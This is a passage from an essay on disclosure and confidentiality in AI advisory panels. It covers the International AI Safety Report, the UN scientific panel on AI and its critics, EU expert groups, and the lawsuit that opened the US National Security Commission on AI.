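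The narrower scope of the 2026 edition is open to a similar suspicion. The edition kept loss of control and dropped bias and privacy, which suits a chair with Bengio's concerns. The narrower scope also avoids duplicating the UN panel's work, which is the reason the foreword gives. Outsiders cannot tell how much each reason counted.

There are good arguments for having Bengio as chair. His reputation probably helps to recruit contributors and to get ministers to read the result. His opinions are public, so readers can allow for them, while a chair with no public record might hold equally strong views that nobody knows about. Bengio's warnings are acceptable under the Academies' standard for points of view if the other contributors balance them. Some do, including Arvind Narayanan, a Princeton computer scientist known for criticising exaggerated claims about AI, who was a senior adviser to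 all three editions. Yann LeCun, who shared the Turing Award with Bengio and Geoffrey Hinton and rejects their warnings, is not listed as a senior adviser to any edition, while Hinton advised on the last two. The lists don't show whether anyone invited LeCun, or how often Narayanan's views prevailed.

Bengio has also sometimes separated his own voice from the collective one. After work on the text of the 2025 edition ended, OpenAI announced striking test results for a new model, o3. He discussed them in a "Chair's note", which readers can recognize as his, and admitted there that until recently he had thought one of the results was out of reach.

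The Chair's advocacy seems less of a problem by itself than when he also makes final decisions that outsiders can't inspect. Publishing the panel's comments with the writers' replies would let readers check whether he had overruled people less worried than he is. It would also make some nominees more guarded, which is the Academies' argument for keeping such comments secret.

A change of institution might help too. In *The Future of International Scientific Assessments of AI's Risks* (2024), Pouget, Dennis and colleagues credited the report with achieving a lot quickly, but criticised its narrow scope, limited set of stakeholders and short initial mandate. They proposed two efforts, a broad process led by the UN and an independent annual report on the risks of advanced AI. They considered several hosts for the annual report, including the OECD and the International Science Council, and wanted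 the two efforts to coordinate but remain independent. A similar arrangement now exists, except that the British government still hosts the report's secretariat, and Bengio chairs one body and co-chairs the other.

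## How do critics and disclosure rules reach into AI advisory panels?

Hilgartner argues that every advisory system controls information. If he is right, reformers can move the barriers around an adviser's backstage but can't remove them. Moving a barrier changes who controls what the public sees, and both sides then change their tactics. For example, a committee that has to meet in public may settle the hard questions by telephone beforehand.

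AI panels have faced at least three kinds of pressure to disclose more. Critics have pressed the UN's scientific panel to publish its members' interests, a member of an EU expert group has described in a newspaper the group's private arguments, and an American judge has made a national commission open its meetings and records.

### The UN panel

In August 2025, the UN General Assembly resolution *Terms of reference and modalities for the establishment and functioning* (2025) created the UN's Independent International Scientific Panel on AI. Its 40 members serve for three years in a personal capacity. They write one report a year, which should inform policy without prescribing it, and can add shorter thematic briefs.

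The resolution calls for donors' contributions to be made public. Candidates must disclose any financial, professional or personal interests that might affect their impartiality, and members must keep doing so. But the resolution doesn't require the UN to publish these disclosures, so the public may not learn who else pays the panel's members.

The resolution also doesn't specify how the panel should make decisions. Oweke explains in *The UN’s AI Panel Could Shape Global Governance* that governments could not agree on detailed principles and settled for a vague text. Oweke, now at the Council on Foreign Relations, previously negotiated on AI at the UN for a bloc of 134 developing countries. Member states of the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC) decide its rules of procedure together, whereas the AI panel's co-chairs and vice-chairs have to write their own rules and then apply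 them.

The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI first met in March 2026 and published a preliminary report on 1 July, a few days before an intergovernmental meeting on AI in Geneva. The report (Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, 2026) describes three months of backstage work, with one three-day meeting in person and more than 60 online, but not how members chose their topics or what they did when they disagreed. According to the disclaimer, the report represents "a broad consensus", and no member "is expected to endorse every single point". The members affirm "broad, but not unilateral, agreement" (presumably meaning "unanimous"). Even so, they commit themselves further than the contributors to the International AI Safety Report, whose disclaimer contains no such statement of agreement.

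The last page is unusually specific about the staff. Oweke reports that governments wanted the UN to give only administrative help and did not want its Office for Digital and Emerging Technologies to run the secretariat. That office coordinates it anyway. The page also names three people from the United Nations University who helped with editing and drafting, and nine rapporteurs from other parts of the UN. A footnote explains that the three drafters answer to the panel on content, but it doesn't mention the rapporteurs.

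### The charge against the panel

António Guterres, the UN secretary-general, had promised that the panel would provide "rigorous, independent scientific insight" (Euronews, 2026). A week after the July launch, Tucker, Dignum and colleagues (2026), five researchers at Umeå University in Sweden, argued in a Tech Policy Press article, *The UN Scientific Panel on AI's Preliminary Report*, that the panel's report had not established this independence. The report names the donors (Germany, Japan, Spain and the Omidyar Network Fund, whose money comes from the technology sector) but not how much they gave or on what conditions, and it includes no declarations of members' interests. The critics objected that readers had to take the panel's independence on trust, though they stressed that none of this was evidence of capture.

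The critics also objected to the panel's collective voice. The panel's mandate includes documenting scientific disagreement, and 40 experts from different fields and regions should have many disagreements, but the critics found a "smoothed broad consensus". They could not tell why frontier AI and catastrophic risk received so much space. The members may have judged these subjects the most urgent, or some prominent members may have favoured what they study. The same doubt applies to the AI Safety Report, whose chair, Bengio, also co-chairs this panel.

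Anyone can confirm most of the charge by reading the report, but the critics overstate it in two places. They quote the disclaimer as "no member endorses every point", which is stronger than the actual wording. They also say it is unclear whether governments can filter the panel's findings, but the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI's *FAQ*, which predates the Geneva meeting, states that the findings are "not subject to UN review or approval". This official account partly answers the question, though it doesn't rule out informal pressure.

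The critics have connections of their own. Dignum sat on the UN advisory body that recommended creating the panel, and Tech Policy Press has received money from the Omidyar Network. The article discloses both facts in a few lines at the end.

The panel does not seem to have replied to the charge directly. Its FAQ presents members' disclosures as a safeguard of impartiality, but the critics had objected that outsiders can't read them. A September press release, the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI's *Key Risk Factors for AI Loss of Control Came Together* (2026), repeated the assurance about UN review and added nothing about members' interests.

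Later that month, Ahmed (2026) reported in *UN Acknowledges 'Conflicts' of Interest After Byline Times Exposes AI Panel’s Ties* that the panel had close ties to donors who had financed OpenAI and Anthropic. The "conflicts" in the title might be interests that members had declared and the UN had dealt with, or something worse. Published declarations would help readers tell the difference.

### A brief for world leaders

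The September press release announced the panel's first thematic brief, about an incident involving OpenAI and the AI company Hugging Face. The panel published the brief on 21 September, as world leaders arrived in New York for the General Assembly's high-level week, and labelled it an "advance unedited version". At the UN this label normally means editors have not finished with the language and layout. Readers can't tell from it whether anyone outside the panel had reviewed the science, and Oweke had already pointed out that briefs receive less scientific scrutiny than annual reports. The press release also looks hurried, since one member's quotation repeats a sentence.

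In October, three of the July critics, Tucker, Dignum and Ericson (2026), objected in *The UN's AI Panel Sees Misalignment. We See Corporate (Mis)Behavior* that the brief treated a failure of corporate oversight mainly as a fault in the AI model. They could make this argument from the brief's text, without a leak. Declarations of interest would not settle the dispute, since people with no money at stake could take either side.

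The October article also shows that a panel may gain little by admitting disagreement. In July the critics had asked for competing scientific views, and the brief reports that some experts find outcomes such as human extinction plausible while others think them highly unlikely. The critics replied that the passage still served to justify concern about the models, even though companies' legal liability was reason enough to act. They again complained of the panel's "structural opacity," so whatever the panel had done since July had not satisfied them.

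### How much should a panel publish?

In July the critics had also asked for meeting summaries and records of deliberation. Defenders of confidentiality have a good case here, because experts need to be able to suggest a bad idea, drop it and change their minds without having it published later. Some evidence comes from the US Federal Reserve, which agreed in 1993 to publish transcripts of its interest-rate meetings after a delay of several years. The economist Ellen Meade and the political scientist David Stasavage later found that its officials became less willing to voice disagreement in those meetings. A panel whose members come from China, Iran, Russia and the United States has a further reason for caution, because an attributed remark could get the speaker into trouble at home.

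These arguments are much weaker against publishing interests. Publishing a list of shareholdings doesn't stop members from speaking freely in a meeting, though it takes away some of their privacy and may deter a few candidates. According to Tucker and colleagues, the European Medicines Agency puts individual members' forms in a searchable database, while the IPCC keeps them confidential but has a standing committee review them. Under the IPCC's method, outsiders still couldn't read the forms, but someone other than the member would check them.

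The UN could also have chosen a different design. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *UN Independent Scientific Panel on AI Input* (2025) suggested an advisory council to encourage political support for the panel's work. The proposal allowed dissenting opinions to be noted, but it also let the council change the report's wording by a two-thirds vote. Readers would have seen more of the disagreement, while the scientists would have had less control over their text. Hilgartner describes reform as this kind of redistribution of control.

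The EU set stricter limits on industry ties for the scientific panel that supports enforcement of its AI Act. Under rules from the European Commission (2025), the experts should be independent of any provider of AI systems or general-purpose models. The Act also makes their declarations of interest public. Oweke counts four members of the UN panel whose main jobs are at large American technology firms. The EU's rule would presumably exclude them.

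Some of the difference between the two panels' rules is justified because they do different work. The UN panel summarises research, while the EU's experts advise on which models to classify as posing systemic risk, according to the European Commission's call for members. Companies whose models are classified this way have extra legal duties. But a ban on industry employees also excludes people with first-hand knowledge of the most advanced systems.

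The EU panel is also less independent of the institution it advises. Under the European Commission's *Article 8 Rules of procedure* (2025), the panel's members adopt their rules by simple majority, but only if the secretariat, which the Commission supplies, proposes the rules and agrees to them. The UN's experts have more freedom to govern themselves and looser limits on their ties to companies. It is too early to know which arrangement produces better advice.

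### Metzinger and the missing red lines

Many of the 52 members of an earlier EU body, the High-Level Expert Group on AI, came from companies or trade associations. The group wrote the EU's ethics guidelines, which appeared on 8 April 2019. One member from outside industry, the German philosopher Thomas Metzinger, attacked them the same day in the Berlin newspaper *Der Tagesspiegel*.

Metzinger wrote that he and a colleague from the online retailer Zalando were assigned to draft "red lines", uses of AI that Europe should never allow. Their candidates included lethal autonomous weapons and government scoring of citizens. The group's chairman, the former Nokia executive Pekka Ala-Pietilä, then gently asked him whether they could drop the phrase "non-negotiable". Industry representatives and other members who wanted a "positive vision" later insisted on removing "red lines" as well. By Metzinger's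 account, the group deleted three of the prohibitions and weakened the rest, which became "critical concerns". He called the result "ethics washing", though he also thought the guidelines were the best in the world.

The group's own documents support part of Metzinger's account by showing that there was a dispute. Its public draft of December 2018 already used the phrase "critical concerns", and in a note in that section the group acknowledged that its members had not agreed on how serious the concerns were. But the wording Metzinger wanted was gone before the group published any draft, so readers can't use the published versions to check who removed it or why.

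Other members presented the outcome more favourably. The philosopher Luciano Floridi, another member, welcomed the guidelines in *Nature Machine Intelligence* that spring. According to the guidelines, the members support the overall framework, though not necessarily every sentence. Neither text contradicts Metzinger about the chairman's request. They differ from him mostly on whether the compromise was respectable. A member who had argued against absolute bans could reasonably have seen the same edits as ordinary drafting. Dignum also belonged to the group, as did Mark Coeckelbergh, who now sits on the UN panel.

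Metzinger's article was open dissent rather than a leak. He signed it, gave his reasons and accepted that colleagues could answer him. The article did reveal some backstage information, as a leak would, including the chairman's private request and the fate of the deleted prohibitions. But readers knew who was speaking and what he had wanted from the group, so they could allow for his point of view instead of having to guess at it, as they would with an anonymous source.

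Metzinger's article appeared after the guidelines were published, so it didn't change them, but it damaged their reception, and "ethics washing" became a standard charge among critics of corporate ethics codes. In June 2019 the same group published policy recommendations that called for a ban on the mass scoring of individuals, and the AI Act later prohibited some forms of social scoring. Metzinger's protest may have helped, but some members of the group had supported a ban from the start, and many outside campaigners also wanted one.

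### Opening a commission by lawsuit

A lawsuit gives outsiders more say in what comes out than they had with Metzinger, who could choose what to reveal. Congress set up the US National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence in 2018. Eric Schmidt, the former head of Google, chaired it, and its 15 members included senior people from Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Oracle. It did most of its early work in private. In September 2019 the Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), a civil liberties group in Washington, sued for access.

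EPIC relied on two laws. The Freedom of Information Act lets anyone request existing records from a federal agency. The Federal Advisory Committee Act requires committees that advise the government to announce their meetings, admit the public and release their papers, with exceptions such as classified material. In December 2019 Judge Trevor McFadden of the federal district court in Washington ruled that the commission was an agency under the Freedom of Information Act. The government argued that it therefore could not also be an advisory committee, but in June 2020 McFadden ruled that it was both.

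After the first ruling, the commission started releasing documents, including a 2019 slide presentation on Chinese technology that described state surveillance as an important early market for AI. The journalist Naomi Klein used the presentation in a May 2020 article for *The Intercept* about Schmidt's influence on American policy. The slides are good evidence of what the commissioners had been shown, but weaker evidence of their beliefs. After the second ruling, the commission began holding full meetings in public, by video, in July 2020. It also published a draft of its final report before voting on it in March 2021.

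Classified material stayed secret, and so did much of the detailed work. The open-meeting rules generally don't cover subgroups that report to the full committee, or meetings held only to gather information or prepare drafts, so members could still talk in private. Hilgartner would predict that the court ruling against the commission drove discussion further backstage. The commission's use of small groups doesn't prove this, because it already worked partly in them before the ruling.

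There is little sign that the openness changed the advice. The commission had already urged the United States to stay ahead of China in AI in its interim report of November 2019, and it did the same at much greater length in its final report. The lawsuit had more effect on critics, who could quote the commission's papers instead of speculating about them.

### The 1997 law and the National Academies

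The National Academies had faced a similar threat two decades earlier. In 1997 a federal appeals court held that the Advisory Committee Act applied to an Academy committee that had revised a guide to the care of laboratory animals. The Academy protested that full coverage would endanger its independence. That December Congress exempted it from the Act but attached conditions. A federal agency may use an Academy committee's advice only if the agency did not control the committee and the Academy followed these rules:

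- It posts the names and short biographies of people it appoints or plans to appoint, and invites public comment on them.
- It appoints nobody with a relevant conflict of interest unless the conflict is unavoidable and the Academy discloses it promptly.
- It opens meetings at which the committee gathers evidence, with limited exceptions.
- It publishes a brief summary of each closed meeting and, with the final report, the names of the main outside reviewers.

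The Academy therefore publishes its uninformative meeting summaries and its lists of reviewers partly because the law requires it to, which makes them harder to see purely as impression management. A list of distinguished reviewers can still lend a report weight even when the law requires the list.

The rules might have changed the dispute over the 1980 diet report, because critics could have challenged authors with food-industry ties before the work was finished. The rules would not have exposed the consumer panel's critical comments on the draft, since the law requires committees to disclose reviewers' names but not their opinions. Committees can still deliberate in private and keep their drafts confidential, so a journalist seeking something like the unpublished 1985 allowances would still need a leak.
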